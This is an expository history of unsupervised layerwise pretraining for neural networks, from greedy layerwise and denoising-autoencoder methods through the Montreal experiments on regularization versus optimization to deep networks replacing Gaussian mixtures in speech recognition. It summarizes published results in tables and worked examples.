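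Greedy layerwise training with labels tests whether the unsupervised part of pretraining matters. This method trains the first hidden layer as part of a classifier with one hidden layer, then discards the output layer, freezes the hidden layer and trains a second hidden layer the same way on the first layer's outputs. Cascade-correlation had used a similar idea one unit at a time.

With fine-tuning afterwards, this method reached an error rate of 2.04%. It made 36 fewer errors than random initialization, which is probably a real improvement, but it did no better than a shallow network and made 63 more errors than autoencoder pretraining. Bengio and colleagues suggested that the procedure was too greedy. Each layer is trained to help a single output layer classify the input, so it may discard information about the class that would become useful only after further layers had combined it. Training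 a layer to reconstruct its input preserves more of that input for the layers above.

Larochelle and colleagues saw support for this view in the logistic autoregression row. That method trains one layer of weights to predict each pixel from all the others, then uses those weights to initialize a hidden layer, although they were not trained for that purpose. It still beat pretraining with labels, but by only 19 images, which is about one standard error if the two networks' mistakes are independent. The autoencoder row is therefore better evidence.

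Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, tested the explanation more directly on a 32-layer convolutional network that sorts small color photographs into ten classes. They split the network into blocks and trained each block with its own classifier, without fine-tuning the whole network afterwards. Test error rose from 7.37% with ordinary training to 10.30% with two blocks, 16.07% with four and 24.59% with sixteen. To measure what information each layer kept, they trained one new network to classify the images from that layer's output and another to reconstruct them. In the ordinary network, information about the class stayed constant across layers while other information about the image gradually decreased. In the greedy version, the first few blocks lost both. Adding a reconstruction loss to each block largely fixed the problem.

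So the labels themselves did not cause the failure. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) explored another remedy, giving the temporary classifier hidden layers of its own so that it can use features that a single output layer cannot.

### When the inputs reveal little about the labels

Unsupervised pretraining can help only if the structure of the inputs is related to the labels. Digits meet this condition well, because images of the same digit resemble one another and form clusters. Bengio and colleagues gave an example that fails it, in which $x$ is drawn from a Gaussian distribution and the target is $\sin(x)$ plus noise, so no number of samples of $x$ alone would reveal the sine function.

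Bengio and colleagues tried pretraining on two tasks less suited to it. The first was to predict a category derived from cotton futures prices, using 13 averages of past returns and squared returns over periods of up to 504 days, with 3,135 training examples. The second was the abalone data set, a standard regression problem about shellfish, with 2,177 training examples. They pretrained networks with two hidden layers, using RBMs. In some runs the first layer also learned from the labels, by adding the contrastive divergence update to an update from the prediction error of a temporary output layer. They found that using the labels in the first layer was enough, because the layers above tended to preserve information about the target once the first layer had captured it.

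| Pretraining | Model of the inputs | Cotton, test error | Abalone, mean squared test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.0% | 4.20 |
| Unsupervised | Binary | 45.0% | 4.47 |
| Unsupervised, with labels in the first layer | Binary | 43.7% | 4.28 |
| Unsupervised | Gaussian | 35.8% | 4.19 |
| Unsupervised, with labels in the first layer | Gaussian | 31.4% | 4.18 |

On the cotton task, the best unsupervised pretraining lowered the error by 7.2 points, and adding the labels lowered it by another 4.4. With 1,000 test examples, those gaps are about 3.3 and 2.1 standard errors. Both figures somewhat overstate the evidence, because averages over long periods probably overlap from one example to the next. On abalone, pretraining lowered the error by at most 0.02.

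The choice of input model mattered as much as the labels. A standard RBM treats each input as the probability that a binary unit is on. This suits pixel brightness but not financial returns, and pretraining with this model made both tasks slightly harder. Adding a squared term for each visible unit to the RBM's energy gives it Gaussian inputs, which can take any value. Larochelle and colleagues found that the input model also mattered for digits with patches of photographs in the background. Test error was 20.29% with binary input units, 21.36% with Gaussian units, and 14.34% with exponentially distributed units restricted to the range from 0 to 1. An autoencoder needs no such probability model, only an output function and a loss that suit the data.

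### Denoising autoencoders

The autoencoder stack was still slightly behind the RBM stack, and nothing in its objective prevented it from copying its input. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, dealt with both problems by changing the task. They set a fixed fraction of the input values, chosen at random, to zero and trained the autoencoder to reconstruct the original from the damaged version. Each time an image came up again, they damaged it differently.

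A small example shows why copying the input no longer works. Suppose that images have four pixels and that the first two always match each other, as do the last two. If the program blanks the first pixel of the training image (1, 1, 0, 0), the encoder receives (0, 1, 0, 0).

1. A network that copies its input with 99% confidence outputs (0.01, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01). Its loss against the original image is −ln 0.01 − 3 ln 0.99 = 4.64. On the undamaged image it would have been 0.04.
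2. Now take a network with two hidden units, one for each pair of pixels. Each has a weight of 10 to both pixels of its pair, and every bias is −5. The first hidden unit receives 10 × 0 + 10 × 1 − 5 = 5 and outputs 0.993. The second receives −5 and outputs 0.007.
3. On the way back, each of the first two pixels receives 10 × 0.993 − 5 = 4.93, which gives a probability of 0.993. The last two get 0.007. The loss is 0.03.

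The second network fills in the missing pixel because its weights encode the rule that the pixels come in pairs. If the program had blanked both pixels of the first pair, no network could have restored them. The method therefore depends on redundancy in the input, which is plentiful in images but may be lacking in problems with only a few inputs.

The program corrupts a layer's inputs only while training that layer. It then passes clean data through the trained layer to produce the next layer's training data, which it corrupts in turn. Fine-tuning also uses clean images.

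Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, trained single autoencoder layers on small patches of natural photographs. An ordinary autoencoder with 200 hidden units for 144 pixels learned weights that looked random. Adding a penalty on large weights, which they tried at ten strengths, produced at best detectors for small blobs. Adding enough random noise to the pixels produced detectors for edges at particular angles, similar to those in the first stage of the brain's visual system. On handwritten digits, more noise led to larger features, such as strokes and loops.

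### Results on harder tasks

Vincent and colleagues then compared networks with three hidden layers on MNIST, eight artificial image tasks and a music genre classification task. Most of the image tasks had 10,000 training images and 50,000 test images. The table gives test error. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.2 points on MNIST, ±0.1 to ±0.4 on the other image tasks, and ±1 to ±2 on music.

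| Task | Support vector machine | RBM pretraining | Autoencoder pretraining | Denoising pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40% | 1.24% | 1.40% | 1.28% |
| Digits, smaller training set | 3.03% | 3.11% | 3.46% | 2.84% |
| Rotated digits | 11.11% | 10.30% | 10.30% | 9.53% |
| Digits on random noise | 14.58% | 6.73% | 11.28% | 10.30% |
| Digits on photographs | 22.61% | 16.31% | 23.00% | 16.68% |
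| Rotated digits on photographs | 55.18% | 47.39% | 51.93% | 43.76% |
| Tall or wide rectangle | 2.15% | 2.60% | 2.41% | 1.99% |
| Same, on photographs | 24.04% | 22.50% | 24.05% | 21.59% |
| Convex or concave shape | 19.13% | 18.63% | 18.41% | 19.06% |
| Music genre | 14.41% | 18.38% | 16.15% | 16.02% |

Denoising autoencoders clearly outperformed ordinary autoencoders, especially on digits with photographic backgrounds, and performed about as well as RBMs. Differences on MNIST were too small to rank the methods. The support vector machine remained competitive on the easier tasks and had the lowest average error on music, although the confidence intervals overlap.

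RBMs remained much better only on digits over random noise. Training teaches an RBM to model how inputs depend on one another, and independent noise has no dependencies, so the hidden units ignore the background. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the noise along with the digit. Vincent and colleagues tried other ways of corrupting the input. The best method set random pixels to black or white and gave extra weight to restoring them. It cut the error on this task to 8.52%, still well above the RBMs' 6.73%.

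Some of the denoising autoencoders' leads over RBMs also depend on tuning. In 2008, the two had nearly equal errors on rotated digits, 10.29% for denoising and 10.30% for RBMs. By 2010 the denoising error was 9.53%, after Vincent and colleagues had selected a different noise level, while the RBM figure was unchanged. The advantage over no pretraining depends much less on tuning. On rotated digits over photographs, a three-layer network that started from random weights had an error above 89%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

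In a last experiment, Vincent and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and trained a support vector machine on the outputs of the third pretrained layer, so the labels never adjusted the layers below. It had a lower error than the fine-tuned network on all ten tasks. The gap was wide on rotated digits over photographs (39.07% against 43.76%) and narrow on digits over random noise (10.16% against 10.30%). On MNIST its error was 0.95%. With layers of random weights, the support vector machine did worse the higher the layer it used, so the gain came from what the pretrained layers had learned. Hinton's network had needed fine-tuning to halve its errors, but here a strong classifier on unsupervised features did better without it. The labels still influenced the result, because Vincent and colleagues had picked the networks by how well they did after fine-tuning.

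## The Montreal experiments on why pretraining helped, 2009 to 2010

By 2009 researchers had good evidence that layerwise pretraining lowered test error, at least on digits, but they disagreed about why. Nearly all the Montreal networks fitted the MNIST training images perfectly, which suggested that pretraining helped by improving generalization. Yet Bengio and colleagues had concluded in 2006 that it mainly made deep networks easier to optimize. Dumitru Erhan and others in the same group used months of computing time on a cluster to investigate. Erhan et al. (2009), in *The Difficulty of Training Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-Training*, credited pretraining with both an optimization and a regularization effect. A year later Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, argued that it was mainly an unusual kind of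 regularizer. Erhan, Courville and colleagues (2010) covered much of the same material in a shorter conference paper with the same title.

### Three explanations

Pretrained and ordinary networks go through the same supervised training, with the same loss and gradient descent, and differ only in their starting weights. To explain why pretraining helps, one has to identify what makes the pretrained weights a better starting point. Erhan and colleagues considered three possibilities.

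Pretraining produces larger weights than the usual small random ones. Perhaps it helps only because a sigmoid network needs starting weights of a more suitable size, and the patterns in them do not matter.

**Easier optimization.** The lower layers of a deep network have to learn features that suit the upper layers while the upper layers are still learning to use them. Pretraining starts the lower layers off with sensible features.

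Pretraining might act as a regularizer by confining gradient descent to solutions whose features reflect the structure of the inputs. Such solutions would fit fewer chance patterns in the training set.

| Explanation | Training error | Test error | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better scale | Same or lower | Lower | Random weights of the same sizes work as well |
| Easier optimization | Lower | Lower | The benefit persists with unlimited data |
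| Regularization | Same or higher | Lower | The benefit grows with layer size and fades as data grow |

More than one of these could be true at once.

### The set-up

The networks had one to five hidden layers of sigmoid units, all of the same width. Erhan and colleagues pretrained some with RBMs and some with denoising autoencoders, and started the rest from random weights. They trained them on MNIST, on distorted MNIST digits, and on Shapeset, a synthetic collection of 10 by 10 images in which the task is to tell triangles from squares. They drew each random starting weight uniformly from the range

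$$\left[-\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}},\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right],$$

where $k$ is the number of connections that the unit receives from the layer below. For a first-layer unit that reads 784 pixels, the weights lie between −0.036 and 0.036.

For MNIST, the Montreal researchers tried a grid of settings, including three layer widths, five learning rates and four strengths of weight penalty, each with ten random seeds, which determine the starting weights. They kept the settings with the lowest validation error for each depth and type of network, then trained new networks with up to 400 further seeds. The search gave pretrained networks more chances to find a good combination, because they had extra settings, such as the pretraining learning rate. The grid did not vary the range of the random starting weights.

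### Depth and luck

Earlier studies had compared networks using one seed or a handful, so nobody knew how much of the difference between two methods came from lucky initial weights. Erhan and colleagues trained hundreds of networks per setting on MNIST. When networks started from random weights, average test error rose with depth beyond two hidden layers, and the spread between seeds and the number of very bad networks grew sharply. Erhan and colleagues could not effectively train networks with five hidden layers from random weights.

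With pretraining, test error fell steadily from one hidden layer to four, and the spread across random seeds stayed about the same. Five layers did worse than four, so pretraining extended the useful depth by about two layers but did not remove the limit on depth.

Erhan and colleagues concluded that depth makes training from random weights more likely to end in a poor "apparent local minimum", a point where gradient descent makes no further noticeable progress. To see whether pretrained networks ended up in different places from the others, they compared the networks' outputs rather than their weights, because reordering a layer's hidden units changes the weights without changing what the network computes. They ran all 10,000 test images through a network and joined its outputs, ten per image, into one list of 100,000 numbers. They repeated this throughout training for 50 pretrained and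 50 ordinary networks with two hidden layers, then used two standard methods to project the lists onto a plane.

Networks of the same kind followed similar paths for about seven epochs, then diverged and never came close again. The pretrained networks occupied a much smaller region, which did not overlap with that of the ordinary networks. They also grew more alike during training, while the ordinary networks grew further apart. The plots are only suggestive, because projecting 100,000 dimensions onto two distorts distances. But they agree with the smaller spread in test error among the pretrained networks, and a regularizer should reduce variation between runs.

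### Keeping the sizes and losing the patterns

To test the scale explanation, Erhan and colleagues pretrained networks with denoising autoencoders and made a histogram of each layer's weights and biases. They then drew new starting values from those histograms, independently for each connection. This keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. For example, if a unit had learned to detect a vertical stroke, with large positive weights along one column of pixels and negative weights on either side, resampling would scatter weights of similar sizes over the image at random.

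The table gives the mean test error on MNIST and the standard deviation across seeds.

| Hidden layers | Ordinary random weights | Resampled weights | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81% ± 0.07 | 1.94% ± 0.09 | 1.41% ± 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.77% ± 0.10 | 1.69% ± 0.11 | 1.37% ± 0.09 |

Resampled weights did slightly worse than ordinary ones with one hidden layer and slightly better with two. The two-layer improvement was 0.08 percentage points, which is less than one standard deviation and a fifth of the 0.40-point gain from real pretraining. The gain from pretraining is at least four standard deviations, so lucky starting weights cannot account for it. That gain amounts to 40 test images, or about 2.2 standard errors if the two networks' mistakes are independent.

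The gain was also as large with one hidden layer as with two, so here, as on the rotated digits, depth alone cannot explain it.

The test is convincing for the weight sizes that pretraining produces, but it does not cover every scale. Erhan and colleagues noted that the histograms had fat tails, with a few very large weights, and that drawing weights independently from such a distribution might even hurt. They also reported results only for one and two hidden layers, where random weights already trained without trouble. A different random scale might still have let networks with four or five hidden layers train well.

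### Test loss against training loss

On MNIST the training error rate is too close to zero to separate the optimization and regularization explanations. Erhan and colleagues therefore used the loss, which keeps falling after the error rate reaches zero. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class.

They trained 400 networks with pretraining and 400 without at each of three depths, and plotted each network's test loss against its training loss after every epoch. Each curve moves left as training loss falls, and turns upward if the network begins to overfit.

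At the same training loss, the pretrained networks consistently had a lower test loss. With two or three hidden layers, they also had a higher training loss than the ordinary networks, as the regularization explanation predicts. With one hidden layer, however, the pretrained networks reached a lower training loss, which looks like an optimization effect. Erhan and colleagues acknowledged that the regularization explanation did not account for this. They guessed that each pretrained layer loses some information about the class, which makes fine-tuning harder in deeper networks.

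A further experiment used networks with three hidden layers, in which none, the bottom one, the bottom two or all three were pretrained with RBMs and the rest started from random weights. On MNIST, each additional pretrained layer improved generalization and left the training loss higher after the same number of epochs. Because the two effects grew together, this is some of the better evidence that pretraining acts as a regularizer.

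Adding an ordinary regularizer, such as a penalty on the squares or absolute values of the weights, helped a network without pretraining a little on MNIST, but much less than pretraining did. A weight penalty favours small weights regardless of the data, whereas pretraining favours features that describe the images.

Pretraining is also harder to control than a weight penalty, which has a coefficient that makes it stronger or weaker. Pretraining has many settings whose effects are hard to predict. According to *Representation Learning*, a chapter of a later textbook that Bengio co-wrote, this is one of its main disadvantages as a regularizer.

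### Small layers

Regularization helps most when a network has enough capacity to overfit, and can hurt one that is already too small. Erhan and colleagues trained networks with 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 units per layer. Pretraining helped the large networks at every depth and hurt the small ones. The pattern was similar for RBMs and denoising autoencoders, and on MNIST, Shapeset and the distorted digits.

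Their explanation is that unsupervised learning captures the largest sources of variation in the images, such as the thickness or slant of a digit, whether or not they help identify it. A layer of 800 units has room for many features, some of which will help tell the digits apart, but a layer of 25 may use most of its capacity on features that don't. They suggested checking this by measuring how much information each hidden unit carries about the class. In a small network, they expected the most informative unit to be less informative with pretraining than with a random start.

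The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining only makes optimization easier, since easier optimization should help small networks too. It is weaker evidence that pretraining acts as a regularizer. A small network might generalize worse after pretraining because it starts with unsuitable features that gradient descent has trouble replacing, which would be an optimization problem.

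### The 20-unit test, twice

The best evidence that pretraining made optimization easier came from an experiment Bengio and colleagues had run in 2006. In their main comparison, even the networks without pretraining had near-perfect training scores. This had troubled them, because those networks should have had a higher training error if pretraining helped optimization.

They suspected that the top two layers were keeping the training error low even though the layers below were badly trained. The last hidden layer and the output layer together form a wide, shallow network, which can memorize the training images even from a more or less random transformation of them. To prevent this, they cut the last hidden layer to 20 units. The table gives the results to two decimals where Larochelle and colleagues later reported them that way.

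| Network with 20 units in its last hidden layer | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, RBM pretraining | 0% | 1.5% |
| Three hidden layers, autoencoder pretraining | 0% | 1.65% |
| Three hidden layers, greedy pretraining with labels | 0% | 1.89% |
| Three hidden layers, random start | 0.59% | 2.20% |
| One hidden layer, random start | 3.6% | 5.00% |

The deep network with a random start misclassified about two of its 50,000 training images when its top layer was wide, and about 295 when that layer had 20 units. Even with 20 units, every pretrained network classified all the training images correctly. Bengio and colleagues took this as confirmation that pretraining mainly helped optimization. Larochelle and colleagues drew the same conclusion in January 2009.

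Both studies used early stopping, which halts fine-tuning when validation error stops improving. Early stopping is itself a regularizer, and it affects training error. If a randomly initialized network begins to overfit sooner, its training stops sooner, perhaps long before it has finished fitting the training set. Its training error then depends on both when training stopped and how well the network could have fit the training set.

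Erhan and colleagues repeated the test and let training continue. The pretrained networks had higher training error but still generalized better. Given enough time, gradient descent from random weights could fit the training images even when one layer had only 20 units. The 2006 result depended on when training stopped, so it no longer counts as evidence of an optimization effect on MNIST.

### Ten million digits

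So far the regularization explanation had fit the results best. It implies that the benefit of pretraining should fade as the training set grows, because a larger set leaves fewer chance patterns to fit. In Bayesian terms, a regularizer acts like a prior over the weights, and enough data outweighs a fixed prior.

Erhan and colleagues tested this on InfiniteMNIST, which generates a practically endless supply of new digits by randomly stretching and bending the MNIST ones. The networks without pretraining learned from 10 million labelled examples. The pretrained ones received 2.5 million updates without labels, then 7.5 million with them. Because every example was new, the researchers could estimate test error by measuring the error on each image before training on it and averaging over the latest 100,000 images. The experiment used a single random seed.

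At the end of training, pretrained networks with one and three hidden layers still outperformed those without it. Without pretraining, the network with three hidden layers did worse than the one with a single layer, even with 10 million examples. The best strength for a weight penalty on this data was zero, as theory predicts.

With an endless stream of new examples, the difference between optimization and generalization almost disappears. Each gradient step on average lowers the error on the whole distribution of digits, so a network that ends with a higher error was optimized less well. Erhan and colleagues accepted that this result favoured the optimization explanation.

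They also measured training error by running the 10 million training examples, in their original order, through trained networks with one hidden layer, with and without pretraining. Both networks did better on the examples they had seen most recently, and the pretrained one had lower error throughout. An ordinary regularizer should make a network do worse on recent examples, because it stops the network from fitting them closely.

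The conference paper contrasted this result with ordinary MNIST, where pretraining had raised the training error. The contrast is weaker than it seems, because the new result came from a network with one hidden layer, and pretraining had also lowered the training loss of such networks on ordinary MNIST. The running error of the three-layer networks is better evidence of a change, since on ordinary MNIST the pretrained ones had fitted the training set less closely than those without pretraining.

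### Early examples and basins of attraction

To reconcile the two sets of results, Erhan and colleagues proposed that early training largely determines where a network ends up. A basin of attraction is a region of weight space from which gradient descent leads to the same minimum. The weights start small, and a sigmoid unit with small weights is almost linear, so the loss surface is fairly smooth at first and a few examples can push the network from one basin into another. As the weights grow, the units become more nonlinear, the surface develops more peaks and valleys, and the network becomes trapped in its current basin.

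On this account, a network with a random start can overfit to the first examples it sees, however many follow. Pretraining uses this decisive early phase to put the network in a basin whose features describe the inputs. It acts as a regularizer because it restricts the solutions that fine-tuning can reach, and its effect persists with more data because fine-tuning never leaves the basin. With a small training set, the benefit is lower test error at the same training error. With a very large one, training and test error converge, so pretraining lowers both.

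They also wrote the idea as a formula. Divide the possible weights into basins $R_1, R_2, \dots$, where basin $R_k$ has volume $v_k$. Let $\pi_k$ be the probability that pretraining lands in $R_k$. The prior over the weights $\theta$ is then

$$P(\theta) = \sum_k \mathbf{1}[\theta \in R_k]\,\frac{\pi_k}{v_k},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\theta \in R_k]$ is 1 if the weights lie in $R_k$ and 0 otherwise. The regularization penalty is $-\log P(\theta)$. For a random start, the same formula holds with different probabilities $r_k$.

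Suppose there are two basins, each of volume 1, and one of them generalizes well. If a random start lands in the good basin 1% of the time, the penalty there is $-\ln 0.01 = 4.6$. If pretraining lands in it 90% of the time, the penalty is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.1$. The penalty is constant inside each basin, so unlike a weight penalty it never pushes the weights in any direction during fine-tuning and acts only through the choice of starting point. Erhan and colleagues offered this as an illustration, since nobody can calculate the probabilities or the volumes for a real network.

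They built the account partly to fit the results it explains, but it also predicts that early examples should matter more than later ones, which they could test. They divided the 10 million examples into ten blocks of a million. They replaced the first block with ten different random draws, kept the other nine fixed, trained a network with one hidden layer on each version, and measured how much the ten networks' outputs varied on a fixed test set. They then did the same for each of the other blocks.

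Changing the early examples affected the final network more than changing most of the later ones. The very last examples also had a large influence, which Erhan and colleagues attributed to a constant learning rate that gives recent examples extra weight. The outputs of pretrained networks varied less than those of ordinary networks, and even the first labelled examples had less influence on them. This fits the idea that pretraining had already determined much of the outcome.

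In a deep belief net trained on the distorted digits, 7.5 million supervised updates hardly changed how the first layer's weights looked, but changed the third layer's more. Erhan and colleagues took this as further evidence that the network was stuck in a basin of attraction. Vanishing gradients are a simpler explanation, since they would make the lowest layer change least whether or not the network was stuck.

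### What "optimization" means

Part of the dispute is over what counts as an optimization effect. In 2006 the term meant a lower training error, and by that definition the MNIST results counted against one. Bengio (2012), in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, used the same experiments as evidence of an optimization difficulty. The essay proposes that human culture helps individual brains learn abstractions they would be unlikely to find alone. Bengio defined local minima by expected error on future examples, so a network that fits its training set but generalizes poorly counts as badly optimized. He also returned to the argument behind the 20-unit test, that a deep network's top layers can memorize the training set while its lower layers remain poorly trained.

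He called the places where training stalls "effective local minima", because the cause may lie in the limits of gradient descent as much as in the shape of the loss. According to *Representation Learning*, researchers later stopped regarding local minima as a serious problem for neural networks, and training usually stops at a point that is not a minimum of any kind. Pretraining might still put a network in a region that it could not otherwise reach, for example because the gradient estimates around that region are too noisy to follow. The basin account's observation that pretrained and ordinary networks end up computing different functions still holds, but it is much less certain why neither kind learns the other's functions.

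### How far the conclusion reaches

All these comparisons measure pretraining against one baseline, a sigmoid network with starting weights from the range $\pm 1/\sqrt{k}$. The study searched over learning rates, layer widths and weight penalties, but it used no other kind of hidden unit, and it tried an alternative to the standard range only in the resampling test on shallow networks. The failure of five-layer networks is therefore established only for this baseline, and it does not show that networks of that depth need unsupervised learning. In the same year, Glorot and Bengio, also at Montreal, showed that the range was a poor choice for deep networks.

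The evidence for a regularization effect depends less on the choice of baseline in cases where networks trained well without pretraining. Ordinary networks with one or two hidden layers fitted MNIST easily, yet pretraining removed about 40 of their roughly 180 errors. These networks had less to gain from a better range of initial weights. The comparison still included no other strong regularizer, because dropout did not yet exist.

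The data were also narrow. Erhan and colleagues wrote that the same experiments on other data might plausibly lead to different conclusions, and there was already some evidence of this. On the cotton futures task, Bengio and colleagues had found that unsupervised pretraining with Gaussian inputs lowered the *training* error from 45.2% to 35.7%, and that adding labels in the first layer lowered it to 27.5%. The test error also fell. By the 2006 definition, that is an optimization effect, on a problem where the network with a random start could barely fit its training examples. Erhan and colleagues noted that deep autoencoders were another exception, because Hinton and Salakhutdinov had found in 2006 that pretraining greatly reduced their training error too. Erhan and colleagues guessed that the autoencoder's narrow middle layer made the difference, though they had not found the same effect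 when they tested a classifier with a narrow layer of 20 units.

The experiments also did not test pretraining with many more unlabelled examples than labelled ones, the situation in which unsupervised learning should help most. On MNIST the networks used the same images for pretraining and supervised training, and on InfiniteMNIST they trained on three times as many examples with labels as without. Speech researchers, who had large collections of labelled recordings, soon tested pretraining on a much bigger practical problem.

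## Speech recognition, 2009 to 2012

In 2009 most speech recognizers combined hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures, both of which engineers had refined for decades. Over the next three years, researchers at Toronto, Microsoft, IBM and Google replaced the Gaussian mixtures with deep networks pretrained as stacks of RBMs. This was the first time layerwise pretraining displaced an established industrial method. The same groups then found that most of the improvement did not depend on pretraining.

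### The older system

A recognizer cuts a recording into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. It reduces each frame to a list of numbers that describe the sound's spectrum. A typical list has 39 numbers, made up of 13 basic values, their rates of change, and the rates of change of those.

The hidden Markov model handles timing. It represents each phone, a single speech sound such as the vowel in "cat", as a chain of three states that roughly match its beginning, middle and end. At every frame the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next one. Chains of phones make up words, and chains of words make up sentences. The recognizer searches for the sentence whose states best fit the frames, while also weighing how probable that sentence is in the language.

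For this search it needs to know how well each frame fits each state. That was the job of the Gaussian mixture, which gives the probability of a frame $o$ in state $s$ as a sum of bell-shaped clusters:

$$p(o \mid s) = \sum_m c_{sm}\, N(o;\, \mu_{sm}, \Sigma_{sm}).$$

Cluster $m$ has centre $\mu_{sm}$, spread $\Sigma_{sm}$ and a share $c_{sm}$ of the state's frames. Engineers first fitted the clusters to the recordings, then adjusted them to reduce recognition errors, a step known as discriminative training.

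A phone also sounds different depending on its neighbours. Large systems therefore modelled triphones, meaning a phone together with the phones before and after it. Most triphones are rare, so those that sound alike shared states. These systems could have thousands of tied states.

Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton explained in *Acoustic Modeling using Deep Belief Networks* why mixture models are inefficient. Suppose that the low frequencies in a frame of sound can show any of 20 patterns and the high frequencies any of another 20, independently. In a mixture model, one cluster produces the whole frame, so the model needs 20 × 20 = 400 clusters. A model in which several causes can act at once needs only 20 + 20 = 40 causes.

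The deep network replaced the mixtures and nothing else. It takes a window of neighbouring frames and outputs a probability for every state, given the sound. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, and Bayes' rule supplies it up to a constant that does not affect the search:

$$p(o \mid s) \propto \frac{P(s \mid o)}{P(s)}.$$

For example, the network might give state A a probability of 0.30 and state B 0.10, when A accounts for 6% of all frames and B for only 1%. Dividing each probability by the state's share of frames gives scores of 5 for A and 10 for B, so B fits the sound better.

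Training the network required a correct state for every frame, and nobody labeled speech by hand in that much detail. Instead, an existing Gaussian-mixture system aligned each recording with its transcript and assigned a state to each frame, so the new method still depended on the old one for its labels.

Researchers had tried this arrangement around 1990, usually with one hidden layer. Those networks were not enough of an improvement to challenge the mixtures.

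### Phone recognition on TIMIT

TIMIT is a small collection of sentences read aloud, and the task is to transcribe their phones. The phone error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra phones as a percentage of the number in the correct transcript. Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton presented *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* at a 2009 workshop. They trained on 462 speakers (about three hours of speech), tuned their settings on 50 others and tested on 24 more.

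The network took 11 frames, or 429 numbers, as input and classified them into one of 183 states, three for each of 61 phones. Hinton's students Mohamed and Dahl pretrained its layers as RBMs, with Gaussian inputs for the first layer, and then fine-tuned the network by backpropagation. On one graphics card, a pass through the training set took about 5 minutes in pretraining and 13 minutes in fine-tuning.

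Mohamed and colleagues varied the depth from one to eight layers of 2,048 units. A second layer lowered the error considerably, and with four or more layers the test error stayed between 23% and 24%. Their best network had four such layers and a fifth layer of only 128 units. Its error was 23.0%, compared with 23.7% when the fifth layer had 2,048 units and 24.4% for the best earlier system on the same test. Pretraining sets all the weights except the output weights, and the narrow layer cuts the number of output weights from about 375,000 to 23,000, which they thought reduced overfitting. They also warned that many of the differences between their networks were not statistically significant.

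Neural networks soon lost their lead over Gaussian mixtures. By 2012 a mixture system with triphone states and discriminative training had an error of 21.7%. Networks that still used the 183 simple phone states then regained the lead with an error of 20.7%, mainly because their input was a more detailed description of the spectrum, which mixtures handle badly.

The 2009 paper did not include a randomly initialized network. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint review by the four groups, supplied the comparison. With six hidden layers, the error was 23.4% from random weights and 22.4% with pretraining. This one-point gain is useful on a small data set, but changing the input representation reduced the error by 1.7 points. *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* used a better unsupervised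 model, whose first layer also models how the inputs vary together, but its error of 20.5% was only 0.2 points below that of the ordinary stack.

### Voice search and telephone calls

The TIMIT benchmark uses clean recordings and does not test word recognition, so success there did not guarantee success in a product. In 2010 Microsoft's speech group began working with the two Toronto students on recordings from Bing's mobile voice search, which were full of background noise, music, hesitation and strong accents. They trained on 24 hours of speech.

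The TIMIT recipe, in which a deep network predicted simple phone states, did not beat Gaussian mixtures with discriminative training. *Summary and Future Directions* (2016), a chapter on the history of this work by Microsoft researchers, reports an error of 37.3% for the network, compared with 39.6% for the Gaussian mixtures before discriminative training and 36.2% after it. When the group had the network predict 761 tied triphone states directly, the error fell to 30.1%. The chapter calls these word errors, but the original work counted sentence errors, where a sentence is wrong if any word in it is wrong.

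Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011) reported a gain of 5.8 percentage points over the best Gaussian-mixture system, or 16% fewer errors. Their network had five pretrained layers of 2,048 units.

Many speech researchers remained unconvinced by results on a private data set until deep networks also did well on Switchboard, a public collection of telephone conversations. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, by Yu, Seide and Li, described a system that was trained on about 300 hours of calls and made up to a third fewer word errors than Gaussian mixtures. The network had seven layers of 2,048 units and predicted 9,304 tied states. The word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5% on one test set and from 23.6% to 16.1% on another. Microsoft's best mixture system, which was trained on nearly seven times as much speech and adapted to each speaker, had error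 rates of 18.6% and 17.1%.

The table gives the main results that Hinton and colleagues collected in their review. All the deep networks in it were pretrained.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search (sentence error) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Switchboard | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
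| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% |

On Google voice input the comparison favours the mixtures, because Google had trained them on a much larger set of recordings than the network.

### The same network without pretraining

Seide, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, trained Switchboard networks of different depths with and without RBM pretraining, a comparison that most of the other projects left out. They plotted the word error rates on the second test set, where the Gaussian mixtures scored 23.6%.

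With one hidden layer, pretraining made no important difference. With two or three layers, it lowered the error by nearly 2 points. The gap then shrank steadily with more layers, to 0.3 points at seven layers, where the error was 17.1% with pretraining and about 17.4% without it. Even with a random start, the seven-layer network beat the mixtures by about 6 points. Hinton and colleagues noted that even two hidden layers without pretraining could outperform the best mixtures, as long as the network predicted tied triphone states. In their review, they estimated the benefit of pretraining on Switchboard at less than one point, which fits the deeper networks but is too low for those with two or three layers.

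This is the opposite of the pattern on MNIST, where randomly initialized networks did worse as depth increased. Seide and colleagues blamed the RBMs, because each layer of pretraining uses approximations, including contrastive divergence, and their errors add up as the stack grows. That may explain why pretrained networks stopped improving at about seven layers, but it does not explain why randomly initialized networks worked so well at that depth.

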